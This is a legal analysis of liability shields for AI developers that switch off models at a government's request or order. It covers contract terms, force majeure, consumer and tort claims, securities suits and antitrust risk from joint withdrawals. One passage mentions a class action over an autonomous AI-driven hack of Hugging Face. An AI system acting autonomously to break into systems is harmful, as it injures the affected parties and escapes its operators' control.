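# Liability shields for companies that comply with government emergency requests

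## What a liability shield does, and why a company might want one

A liability shield is a legal rule that blocks or limits lawsuits over conduct a government requested or ordered, or shifts their cost to someone else. US law contains many, including ones Congress created for phone companies that helped with surveillance, firms that pass on warnings about cyberattacks, and vaccine makers during a public health scare. The question of whether to grant such protection now arises for artificial intelligence. A government that thinks an AI model is dangerous may want it switched off quickly, but the developer (the company that built the model and sells access to it) has customers who have paid for it to stay on.

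Suppose a federal official calls a developer's chief lawyer one evening and says that criminals are using the company's newest model to break into hospital networks. The official asks the company to switch the model off that night. Thousands of businesses have built the model into their own products.

If the company agrees, its business customers will complain first, because their contracts promise them access. Some will want the developer to cover refunds to their own customers. Individual subscribers may seek compensation for service they paid for but did not get. Shareholders may sue if the share price drops and they think the company hid the risk of a shutdown. If the official made the same request to several developers and they agreed among themselves to act together, competition authorities may ask whether they colluded to restrict supply.

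If the company refuses and nothing happens, hardly anyone has a claim. If the attacks continue, hospitals and patients can sue, and the telephone call is their best evidence because it shows the company knew about the attacks when it left the model running. Shareholders can sue directors who ignored the warning. The government can also replace its request with an order if a statute gives it the power.

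Lawsuits over harm from AI systems in use have already begun. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-fraud statute and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Both examples illustrate the legal risk of refusing an emergency request. Fear of lawsuits therefore gives a company reasons both to comply and to refuse, and a shield for companies that comply would weaken only the reason to refuse.

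### Requests and orders

Most of what a court would later decide about that evening depends on whether the official requested a shutdown or ordered one. A company may lawfully refuse a request, but disobeying an order carries a legal penalty. Whatever the tone of the call, it was an order if the law gives the official power to command a shutdown and the official used that power.

When a developer shuts down a model at the government's request, a customer may sue for breach of contract. Many commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing when a listed event outside its control prevents it, and the lists commonly include acts of government. A developer that was ordered to shut down can invoke the clause because it had no lawful way to keep the model running. If the government only made a request, the developer could lawfully have kept the model running,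 so the customer's lawyer will argue that the company's own decision caused the outage, and good motives are not much of a defense to a contract claim.

A company can challenge a written order in court and show it to anyone who sues, while a request made by telephone may leave no record except two people's recollections. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but a company that gave something up voluntarily will struggle to show that the government took it.

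An official can also pressure a company without ordering it to act, for example by mentioning in passing that the department is reviewing the company's federal contracts. Courts have sometimes accepted informal pressure as an excuse for not performing a contract. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court allowed an aircraft maker to excuse late deliveries of airliners because the government had informally demanded that it put military production first during the Vietnam War. But that ruling came years after the late deliveries, and a defence production statute backed the government's demands. A lawyer advising a company while an official waits for an answer can't count on the same result.

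### Kinds of shield

A legislature that wants to protect the company can choose among six main devices, which differ in how far the lawsuit proceeds and who bears the loss.

| Kind | What happens to the lawsuit | Who bears the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | It ends at the outset, whatever its merits | The person who suffered it | In 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss suits against phone companies that had helped with surveillance, once the attorney general filed a certification: a signed statement that the government had asked for the help and called it lawful |
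| Affirmative defence | It goes ahead, and the company wins if it proves the defence | The person who suffered it, if the proof succeeds | A maker of military equipment can defeat a claim of bad design by proving that it followed specifications the government approved and passed on the dangers it knew of |
| Damages cap | It goes ahead, but the award cannot exceed a fixed limit | The company up to the limit, the injured person beyond it | After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance |
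| Preemption | It fails, because federal law displaces the state law it rests on | The person who suffered it, unless federal law offers another remedy | Patients generally cannot use state law to attack the design of a medical device that has passed the federal regulator's full review |
| Indemnity | It goes ahead, and the government repays the company | The taxpayer | Under a 1958 statute the armed forces can promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work |
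| Substitution | It goes ahead with the government as defendant in the company's place | The taxpayer, if the claim succeeds | In 1976 Congress sent claims over the swine flu vaccine to the federal government and away from the manufacturers |

Immunity is worth the most to a company because it saves it legal fees as well as damages. An affirmative defence may also defeat the claim, but only after two years of handing over documents. With a cap, the company at least knows the most it could owe and can insure against it. With an indemnity, the company has to fight the suit itself and trust that it will be reimbursed. These categories overlap in practice. For example, the defence for military suppliers works as an affirmative defence, but courts based it on the idea that federal interests displace state law, which is a form of preemption.

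None of the six shields eliminates the loss; they only change who pays for it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software stops working because a developer shut down the underlying model at the government's request. Under an immunity, the hospital bears the cost of the cancelled appointments, while under an indemnity it may recover that cost from the developer, which the government then reimburses with public money.

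This is why some people oppose shields. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, as calling "robust legal liability" an essential part of any way to reduce the harms of AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal for federal hazard levels and independent examiners, objects that legal rules written for weapons and military equipment may already protect AI companies when their models fail, even where the company should have foreseen the risk. Both objections concern harm from models that are running. A shield limited to losses from switching a model off would not block claims for that harm, so the objections apply only if a statute's wording lets the protection extend further.

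### Protection before and after the event

Congress can pass a shield in advance or retroactively. It passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 in advance, so that companies could know which lawsuits they would be protected from before they shared any information. It granted phone companies immunity in 2008, after customers had already sued them, and it capped the airlines' liability eleven days after the September 11 attacks.

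A liability shield can directly affect a company's decision whether to comply only if it exists when the government makes its request. A company may hope that Congress will shield it retroactively, as it has done for cooperative firms before, but that vote could take years and could fail. Retroactive shields are also harder to justify to the people they hurt, who already have claims and may be pursuing them.

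One advantage of passing a shield after an emergency is that the legislature can first find out how officials behaved and roughly how much customers lost. Whoever drafts a shield in advance has to describe an emergency that nobody has seen yet. A description that is too narrow won't reassure a company deciding whether to comply with a request, while one that is too broad will cover favours to officials that had nothing to do with an emergency.

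### What the US government now asks of developers

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for models that score above a threshold ("covered frontier models"). A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

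All of this happens before release. The order does not provide for asking or ordering a developer to withdraw a model that customers already use, and it does not protect developers from lawsuits. Its terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect developers' secrets when they hand over models, but do not address claims by their customers. Trump also included the standard clause denying anyone a right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, so a developer that lost money by cooperating could not use the order to demand repayment. The lack of a shield is not very surprising, because a president cannot ordinarily bar private lawsuits without an act of Congress.

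The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new ones. This assurance is narrower than it looks, because another clause preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. Later the same month, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part in the executive order's voluntary framework may prove close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. OpenAI announced within days that it would comply, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). If the commentary is right, a developer that agrees to take part is under pressure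 much like that of an order, but has no order to show a court.

The detailed rules might help, but outsiders cannot read them. In early August, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the resulting rules as secret, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details of the new process were confidential. The rules could include a promise to withdraw models on request, an indemnity, or both, but there is no public evidence of either.

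The second arrangement is a short nonbinding pact that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, and Duball call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

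As Mascellino sets out the terms, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies added to their pledges in early December. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for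 finishing their work.

Neither Mascellino's account of the four layers nor Stan's list of deadlines includes a promise to withdraw a model when the government asks, or any protection from lawsuits. The closest commitment is that the internal team and the board committee will see that problems get fixed. Fixing a serious fault could well mean taking a model offline, but the company would make that decision itself, and a customer could sue over it as over any other business decision.

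Trump called the pact "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The pact adds to the pressure on a developer to agree to an official's request, but it does not help the developer in court afterwards, because a promise to the president does not change a contract with a customer.

A statute could still follow, since the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls that reference vague. Political signals that week suggested legislation was unlikely. The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), and Duball described the president as opposed to federal AI legislation and Congress as at an impasse. Most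 of the devices in the table would require Congress to act.

So the official who calls at eight in the evening is making a request, unless a statute gives them the power to command. Neither the June order nor the published terms of the September pact protects the developer if it agrees. Would that make developers slower to comply?

Delay is a bigger concern here than outright refusal. A company with a credible warning of attacks on hospitals would probably switch the model off eventually. But its lawyer may first want the request in writing, the name of the statute, and a call with outside counsel, and may propose cutting off only new customers in the meantime. During a fast cyberattack, the harm done in those hours could exceed the value of all the contract claims combined, and a shield that prevented the delay would then be worth the loss of those claims. But the delay may have other causes,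 such as doubt about the official's evidence or reluctance to lose revenue. In that case, a shield would take away the customers' claims without getting the model switched off any sooner.

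## What customers, users and investors could claim after a withdrawal

Business customers would sue under their contracts. They would have to show that the developer promised to keep the model available and broke that promise, defeat any excuse the developer raises, and prove losses that the contract does not exclude or cap. The big developers have written their standard contracts to make each of these steps hard. This limits what a liability shield could add, because a shield only matters for claims that might otherwise succeed.

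### What developers promise

Developers promise less than many of their customers probably assume. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses that build on its models, let customers use "the Services" as a whole, "as available". Anthropic expressly refuses to guarantee uninterrupted use. If one model were withdrawn and the others still worked, a customer would have trouble finding a term that entitled it to the withdrawn model.

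OpenAI promises somewhat more in its services agreement of May 2025. It warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and a customer could argue that OpenAI breaches this warranty if a documented model no longer responds. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, on 30 days' notice. Leaving could be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due at once when the agreement ends, unless the customer terminated for cause. It is unclear whether leaving over a lost feature counts as termination for cause.

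Google Cloud, in its terms of April 2026, and AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, both promise customers 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or a material function of one. Withdrawing a model in one evening breaks that promise unless an exception applies. The company could reply that removing one model from a catalogue of dozens does not discontinue a "service". A customer whose whole product ran on that model would have a decent argument that it does.

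Customers who buy a model through a cloud company may be subject to a second contract. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that models on Bedrock, its service for renting other companies' models, may carry the seller's own licence terms. AWS can also end its agreement with the customer immediately if a technology partner ends its relationship with AWS or requires AWS to change how it provides the technology. So if the developer withdraws the model, the reseller has its own grounds for ending its contract with the customer.

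### The right to switch off at once

The four contracts compare as follows.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without cause | 30 days' notice | No such right | 30 days' notice for most services | 30 days' notice |
| Grounds for immediate suspension or termination | The law prohibits the service; a risk to the service or an attack on it; a material rise in costs; the customer's violations | The law requires it; dangerous use by that customer; the customer's violations | The law requires it; protection of the service or of other customers; the customer's violations | Compliance with the law or with government requests; dangerous use by that customer; the customer's violations |
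| Service-level credits (automatic discounts for downtime) | None in the terms | None in the agreement | In separate agreements | In separate agreements, but not for a suspension |
| Excluded losses | Indirect losses, lost profits, cost of a substitute | Indirect losses, lost profits | Indirect losses, lost revenue and profits | Indirect losses, lost profits, unavailability itself |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service concerned |
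| Force majeure wording | Anything beyond reasonable control, with no list | The list includes "governmental action" | The list has disasters, terrorism, riots and war | The list includes "acts or orders of government" |

ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, has a newer OpenAI agreement, dated January 1, 2026. It has the same cap and exclusion of indirect losses, and largely the same grounds for suspension. Google Cloud widened its suspension rights in September 2026, but the changes that ConductAtlas (2026) reports concern unpaid bills and dishonest customers.

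All four companies can stop serving a customer immediately when the law requires it. An order backed by a statute therefore defeats most contract claims without any need to argue force majeure. Anthropic can stop service if it "reasonably believes" the law prohibits it, even if that belief is wrong. Its terms also deny liability for any loss the suspension causes the customer.

A government request is harder to fit into this wording. Only AWS's terms mention requests, allowing it to terminate immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". That clause ends the customer's whole agreement, which is a drastic way to remove one model. To withdraw a single service, AWS would do better to use a different exception, which lets it skip the 12 months' notice when it has to address an emergency.

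The other three would have to rely on their security clauses. Google Cloud is in the best position, because it can suspend one customer to protect other customers and their users, and can skip the 12 months' notice to deal with a material security risk. Those terms fit quite well if criminals are using a Google model to attack hospitals that are themselves Google Cloud customers. Anthropic can suspend service over a risk "to" its services or an attack "on" them, but in the hospital example the danger comes from the service. OpenAI can act in a "Security Emergency", which it defines by what the particular customer or that customer's users are doing. It could use that clause to cut off the criminals, but a company that uses the same model to schedule appointments has not caused any emergency, and OpenAI has promised reasonable efforts to keep a suspension narrow.

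A developer can also switch off more than an order covers. The June 2026 directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) explains that Anthropic did this because the directive's scope made selective compliance impractical. An American customer with only American staff could argue that no law stopped Anthropic from serving it. Anthropic would answer that it could not tell that evening which customers had only American staff. I expect a court or arbitrator to accept that answer for the first few days, but it gets weaker with time because a developer can eventually build a nationality check.

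### Force majeure

A developer whose suspension clause does not cover the withdrawal can fall back on force majeure. All four force majeure clauses require a cause beyond the company's reasonable control, and a government order easily meets that test. Some of the wording may also cover requests. OpenAI's "governmental action" is broad enough to describe a phone call from an official, and the word "acts" in AWS's list suggests that something short of an order may count. But the control test is hard to meet with a request, because a company that could lawfully have refused still had control over the outcome.

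Much also depends on which law applies. *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel, contrasts New York with Delaware. New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly. The clause has to name the event, and a phrase like "any other cause" covers only events similar to those listed. Delaware courts have been more willing to enforce broad wording between sophisticated companies. Neither state's approach settles the matter for Anthropic or OpenAI, because both have chosen California law for their American customers and Irish law for those in Britain and most of Europe.

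Even under New York's narrow approach, a clause can cover a government order that it doesn't list. In *JN Contemporary Art v. Phillips Auctioneers* (2022), a federal appeals court excused an auction house that had cancelled a sale during the pandemic. The contract's clause listed natural disasters but not government orders, yet the court held that the pandemic and the governor's restrictions were circumstances beyond the parties' control. The ruling helps Google Cloud, whose clause has a similar list.

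However, a case that Quinn Emanuel cites suggests that a government request may not excuse a company that complies with it. In *Macalloy v. Metallurg* (2001), a manufacturer had closed its plant because environmental rules made it too costly to run. A New York court refused to excuse the company because it had shut down "voluntarily". Macalloy was trying to save money, which is a less sympathetic motive than protecting hospitals. But the court's reasoning depended on the company's freedom to choose, and a developer that agrees to a request has the same freedom.

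The developer also has to prove its excuse. It must identify the obligation it could not perform, show that the government's action caused the failure, and show what it did to limit the disruption. If the contract requires notice, a developer that gives it late can lose the excuse, as a racetrack company did in the *Magna Entertainment* bankruptcy. If the developer gives an unfounded notice, such as one claiming that the government forced it to withdraw when an official had only made an informal phone call, the customer may treat the notice as an announcement that the developer will not perform.

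### When the contract is silent

Some contracts have no force majeure clause. Courts then apply the doctrine of impracticability, which excuses a party when an unexpected event makes performance unreasonably difficult. The usual statement of the doctrine is in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute that courts often follow. Its section 261 excuses a party if three things are true:

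- an event made performance impracticable
- the party was not at fault
- both sides had assumed when they made the contract that the event would not happen

Under section 264, a "governmental regulation or order" counts as the kind of event section 261 requires if having to comply with it makes performance impracticable. The developer does not have to prove that nobody expected the government to intervene, though a contract can still put that risk on the developer. Under the commentary to section 264, technical distinctions between laws, regulations and orders don't matter, and the order need not be valid as long as the party acted in good faith and tried, where appropriate, to avoid it. A developer could therefore obey a legally doubtful order and litigate afterwards.

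The words "having to comply" are a problem for a developer that received only a request. The *Eastern Air Lines* decision extended the idea of government compulsion to informal demands, but in unusual circumstances. Section 1511 of California's Civil Code also excuses performance that "the operation of law" prevents, even if the contract provides otherwise, but a request does not operate as law.

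Under the *Restatement*, a customer who paid in advance can recover the value of any service it did not receive, even if the developer's failure to deliver is excused. A temporary order normally suspends the developer's duty rather than ending it, so after an 18-day shutdown the contract would remain in force and the developer would owe a partial refund. Many written contracts override these default rules. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) reports a Queen Mary University of London study of AI companies' standard terms. The study found that these terms often treat government orders as force majeure but usually still require customers to pay.

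### What the claims could add up to

Suppose a withdrawn model's customers pay a total of $1 billion a year for it and lose access for 18 days.

| Outcome | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata refund | $1 billion × 18 ÷ 365 | About $49 million |
| Cost of a substitute that is 50% dearer | $49 million × 1.5 | About $74 million |
| Every customer recovers up to a standard cap | 12 months' fees | $1 billion |
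| Customers paying a fifth of the fees have caps of three years' fees, and everyone reaches the cap | $800 million + $600 million | $1.4 billion |

The caps are at least about 20 times the refund, but they are only the most a customer could recover. To reach the standard cap, a customer would have to prove that losing the model for 18 days caused it direct losses equal to a year's fees. Its biggest losses are likely to be lost sales and refunds to its own customers, which all four contracts mostly exclude. Anthropic also excludes the cost of a substitute, normally the first thing a disappointed buyer claims. The customer could therefore claim little more than the price of the missing service.

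Even $49 million may be too high. Businesses that pay per use stop paying when they stop using the model, so they have nothing to reclaim for those days. Refunds matter mainly to customers with subscriptions or prepaid commitments. Customers who switched to another of the developer's models still received some value for what they paid.

A longer shutdown would not increase damages in proportion, because courts usually refuse to award damages for any period after the defendant could have lawfully ended the contract. A company that can end its contracts on 30 days' notice can argue that its customers were never guaranteed more than 30 days' service, worth about $82 million in this example. OpenAI could not use this argument, because its agreement gives it no right to end the contract without cause.

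Customers would look for ways around the liability cap. OpenAI's cap does not apply to "willful misconduct", and a lawyer could argue that deliberately switching off a paying customer qualifies. That argument is weak if the law required the shutdown and stronger if the government only requested it, although acting on an official's warning looks very different from misconduct. California law does not help customers much either. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that companies can limit their liability for a pure breach of contract, though not for wilful injury.

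Many customers would never sue. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS send most disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions. A business that pays $10,000 a year would lose about $490 of service in 18 days, which is less than a lawyer would cost. OpenAI also requires whoever starts an arbitration to pay the filing fees, and it groups similar claims into batches of up to 50. Consumer lawyers have filed thousands of small claims at once against other companies so that the fees alone would force a settlement, and OpenAI's terms weaken that tactic.

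Large customers can negotiate better terms. A month before the withdrawal, Shelkey (2026) wrote in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* that contracts still usually capped liability, but that sophisticated buyers were pushing for performance guarantees and for liability tied to results. Developers were resisting some of these demands.

The US government got better terms. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, approved in April 2026, gives them a pro-rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for. In the standard agreement, fees are non-refundable unless the law or another clause provides otherwise. So if federal officials asked OpenAI to withdraw a model permanently, federal agencies would have a clearer right to a refund than private companies. The federal agreement also limits a suspension to the time reasonably necessary and removes the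 liability cap for deaths and injuries that OpenAI causes by negligence.

Customers with ordinary business contracts could claim very little if the government ordered the withdrawal. If it only requested the withdrawal, they could argue for compensation, but the sums would be modest for a large developer. Immunity from these claims would mostly save the developer legal fees and some refunds. Claims that do not depend on a business contract are harder to predict.

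### Consumers

Individual subscribers also have contracts, which as written protect the developer even more. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover its chatbot and paid plans such as Claude Pro. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Anthropic denies liability for "any suspension or discontinuation of the Services". According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI caps what a consumer can recover at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, and requires users to arbitrate individually unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account.

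Courts do not always enforce such sweeping clauses. After universities closed their campuses in the pandemic, students sued to recover part of their tuition, and Quinn Emanuel contrasts two of the resulting appeals. Pace University won because its emergency clause covered only unforeseen events beyond its control and gave examples of them. New York University had reserved the power to change its courses at any time without notice. The court found that power too unlimited to defeat the students' claims and let the case continue. A developer's clause that denies liability for every suspension, whatever the reason, is more like New York University's.

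Consumers can also rely on statutes that apply regardless of the contract's terms. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act prohibits companies from advertising services with qualities they do not have, and consumers cannot waive its protection. If a developer advertised a powerful new model to sell annual plans and withdrew it three days later, subscribers could claim that the advertisement misled them. They would have a much better case if the developer already knew that officials were considering a shutdown. If the request came as a surprise, the advertisement was true when the company published it.

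How much consumers could recover depends almost entirely on whether they can sue together. Eighteen days of a $20-a-month plan are worth about $12, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. For ten million subscribers the total is about $118 million, more than twice the business refund in the example above. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court stopped states from striking down class-action waivers just because the individual claims are small. Most American subscribers are therefore limited to individual arbitration, but state attorneys general are not parties to the contract and can sue in court on consumers' behalf.

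European consumers are better placed to bring claims. A 1993 EU directive lets courts set aside unfair terms in consumer contracts, and ConductAtlas notes that it may limit liability caps that deprive people of a real remedy. A 2019 directive on digital services entitles consumers to a price reduction, or to end the contract, if a service no longer matches what the trader promised. A US government order or request would not obviously excuse the developer from giving a French consumer that price reduction, and a liability shield passed by the US Congress would not bind a French court.

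### People who were hurt

Suppose a hospital's triage software stops working when the model behind it is withdrawn, and a patient dies waiting for care. The family never agreed to Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms, so the liability cap and arbitration clause don't bind them. They would sue for negligence and have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

American courts have been reluctant to find such a duty when a supplier cuts off a service. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant fell on dark basement stairs during the New York City blackout of 1977. The state's highest court barred him from suing the electric company because his landlord was the customer for the stairwell's electricity. The judges worried that a company serving millions would otherwise face almost unlimited claims. A developer could make the same argument about the users of its customers'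 products. California courts weigh several factors, including how foreseeable the harm was, so a family would have a better chance there.

The claim would be stronger if the developer had encouraged people to depend on the model for their safety, or could have given a few hours' warning without risk. Even in an emergency, a court could ask why the developer did not first move hospitals to an older model. The claim would be weaker if the hospital had no backup. Google Cloud forbids customers to use its services for "High Risk Activities", meaning uses where a failure could be expected to cause death or injury.

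Third parties who only lost money have a weak claim. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court refused to let local businesses sue in negligence for income they lost when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured the businesses or damaged their property. A shop that lost sales because its supplier's chatbot went offline is in the same position.

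Some contracts make customers pay for injury claims against the provider. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a customer has to cover OpenAI's costs when someone sues over the customer's application. Google Cloud has a similar clause, and AWS makes customers pay for claims about their use of its services. If the family sued OpenAI over the triage software, OpenAI could ask the software's maker to cover the claim. The maker would object that its application failed only because OpenAI switched off the model, and it is not clear who would win that argument. A shield that protected only the model developer could leave the software maker to bear the cost of the family's claim alone.

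### Shareholders

Investors are not parties to customer contracts either, and their claims could be far larger. If a developer worth $500 billion loses 4% of its value on news of a withdrawal, its shareholders lose $20 billion, about 400 times the refund in the example. But investors would need to show that the company misled them, because a fall in the share price is not in itself a legal wrong.

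Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money because of it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving something out violates the part of the rule on misleading statements only if the omission makes another statement misleading. A developer that said nothing about government pressure is therefore safer under this rule than one that said its relations with regulators were excellent.

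Risk warnings can themselves mislead investors. Companies routinely warn that a government "may" restrict their products, but the federal appeals court that covers California has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a risk as hypothetical when, according to the investors, it had already materialised. A developer could easily face a similar claim during a confidential emergency if officials asked it to prepare to withdraw a model and keep quiet, and two days later it published a report that described withdrawal only as a possibility.

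The standard is stricter when a company sells new shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover from the company for an important error or omission in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. Their damages cannot exceed the shares' offering price. Anthropic was still private in June 2026 but has since published a prospectus, so a second withdrawal would carry this risk, unlike the first.

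Shareholders could also sue the directors for agreeing to a request that cost the company money. This claim would probably fail. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, defer to decisions that directors make honestly, on reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. Anthropic's directors have some extra discretion because the company is a public benefit corporation, which requires them to balance profit against a stated public purpose.

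A statute that blocked every suit "arising from" a withdrawal might also bar these securities claims. That would be strange, because the investors are complaining about what the company told them, and a company can switch off a model without misleading anyone. If secrecy is the problem, a rule letting the company delay disclosure for a few days would address it more directly.

### How lawyers advised changing the contracts

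Within days of the June 2026 withdrawal, law firms told customers to reread their contracts. Mishcon de Reya warned that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation, and told clients to check what remedies they had, if any. Steptoe advised companies to consider continuity when choosing a supplier and not to rely on a single model for anything critical.

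Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that might call a suspended model and to record when access stopped and which model replaced it. It also advised them to check what they had promised their own customers before switching, since a contract or a sector's rules might require them to test the replacement first. The records of the suspension and replacement would also be useful evidence if a company later wanted to prove its losses.

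Bristows, which made the most detailed suggestions for redrafting, advised customers with enough bargaining power to take regulatory changes out of the force majeure clause and deal with them separately. The provider would have to give proper notice, try to overcome the disruption and restore the service quickly. Customers could leave without penalty if a model central to the deal became unavailable, or pay less if they had to use a weaker one. Bristows also wanted the provider to find out whether export controls apply to its product and to obtain the permits. Quinn Emanuel, writing about data centres, recommended expressly naming export controls and changes in the law. It added that companies in the middle of a supply chain should check that their contracts match, so that they can rely on the same excuses with their customers as their suppliers can with them.

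Bristows wrote with government orders in mind, and accepts that no customer can expect a provider to break the law. A request isn't legally binding, so the contract needs different wording to cover it. A developer could copy AWS and reserve the right to suspend a model when a government asks, perhaps only if the request is in writing and cites a threat to life or critical infrastructure. In return, customers could demand an automatic refund for the days they lose. Such a clause would settle most of the contract claims in advance without an act of Congress, and the developer's lawyer could find the answer in the company's own terms when the request arrives. It would not cover claims by shareholders or injured third parties. And if big customers negotiate the exit rights and fee reductions that Bristows recommends, the next withdrawal will cost developers more than it would under the standard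 terms, even when they are obeying an order.

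## When a joint withdrawal could break competition law

Customers who lose access to one developer's model have mostly modest contract claims. If several developers withdraw their models together, customers may also be able to sue under competition law for three times their losses. Developers have a reason to act together, because a developer that withdraws alone may lose business without making the hospitals much safer, since both criminals and paying customers can switch to a rival's model.

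Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a claim under it requires an agreement. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers agreements to stop developing AI and finds little risk where each company decides for itself, even under public pressure. The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a finished model.

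Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two tests. Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefited competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, so the court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into this group, and switching off a product directly limits output.

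### One developer acts on a request

If the official calls only one developer, and that developer switches off its model that night, a section 1 claim would almost certainly fail. A court would ask whether the developer had agreed with a competitor to switch off the model. The developer agreed with the official, but the government does not sell competing AI models.

If the official issued an order, the developer's position is even stronger. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent ceiling had not conspired with anyone, because the city had imposed the ceiling on them. Felstead applies this reasoning to AI and argues that obeying a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors.

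Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation, including by a company acting alone. A dominant developer could face liability if it used the emergency to cut off only customers that compete with it. Switching the model off for everyone is unlikely to help it build a monopoly, because that sends business to rivals.

The developer can still put itself at legal risk if its chief lawyer gives in to the temptation to ask a counterpart at another company whether it got the same request and what it plans to do. That conversation doesn't prove the companies agreed to withdraw together, but a plaintiff's lawyer would use it as the main evidence that they did.

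### Several developers act on separate requests

If the official calls four developers and all four switch off their models by midnight, a court would ask whether each made its own decision. Similar behaviour alone is not enough to prove a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for doing so. The official's calls would be a good explanation for the four withdrawals without any agreement among the developers.

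However, what the official says on those calls matters. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Nobody produced direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the manager had asked the others, and each stood to lose business if it went along and the others did not.

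AI developers would have the same incentive. If the official says "I'm asking all four of you, and it only works if everyone does it", the call starts to resemble the cinema manager's letter. A developer that replies "we will if the others will" increases the legal risk, especially if the official passes the message on. A developer is safest if it decides on the official's evidence alone, writes down its reasons, and doesn't ask what the others will do.

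Developers have already made conditional offers in public. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A plaintiff could argue that this statement invited the other developers to make an agreement.

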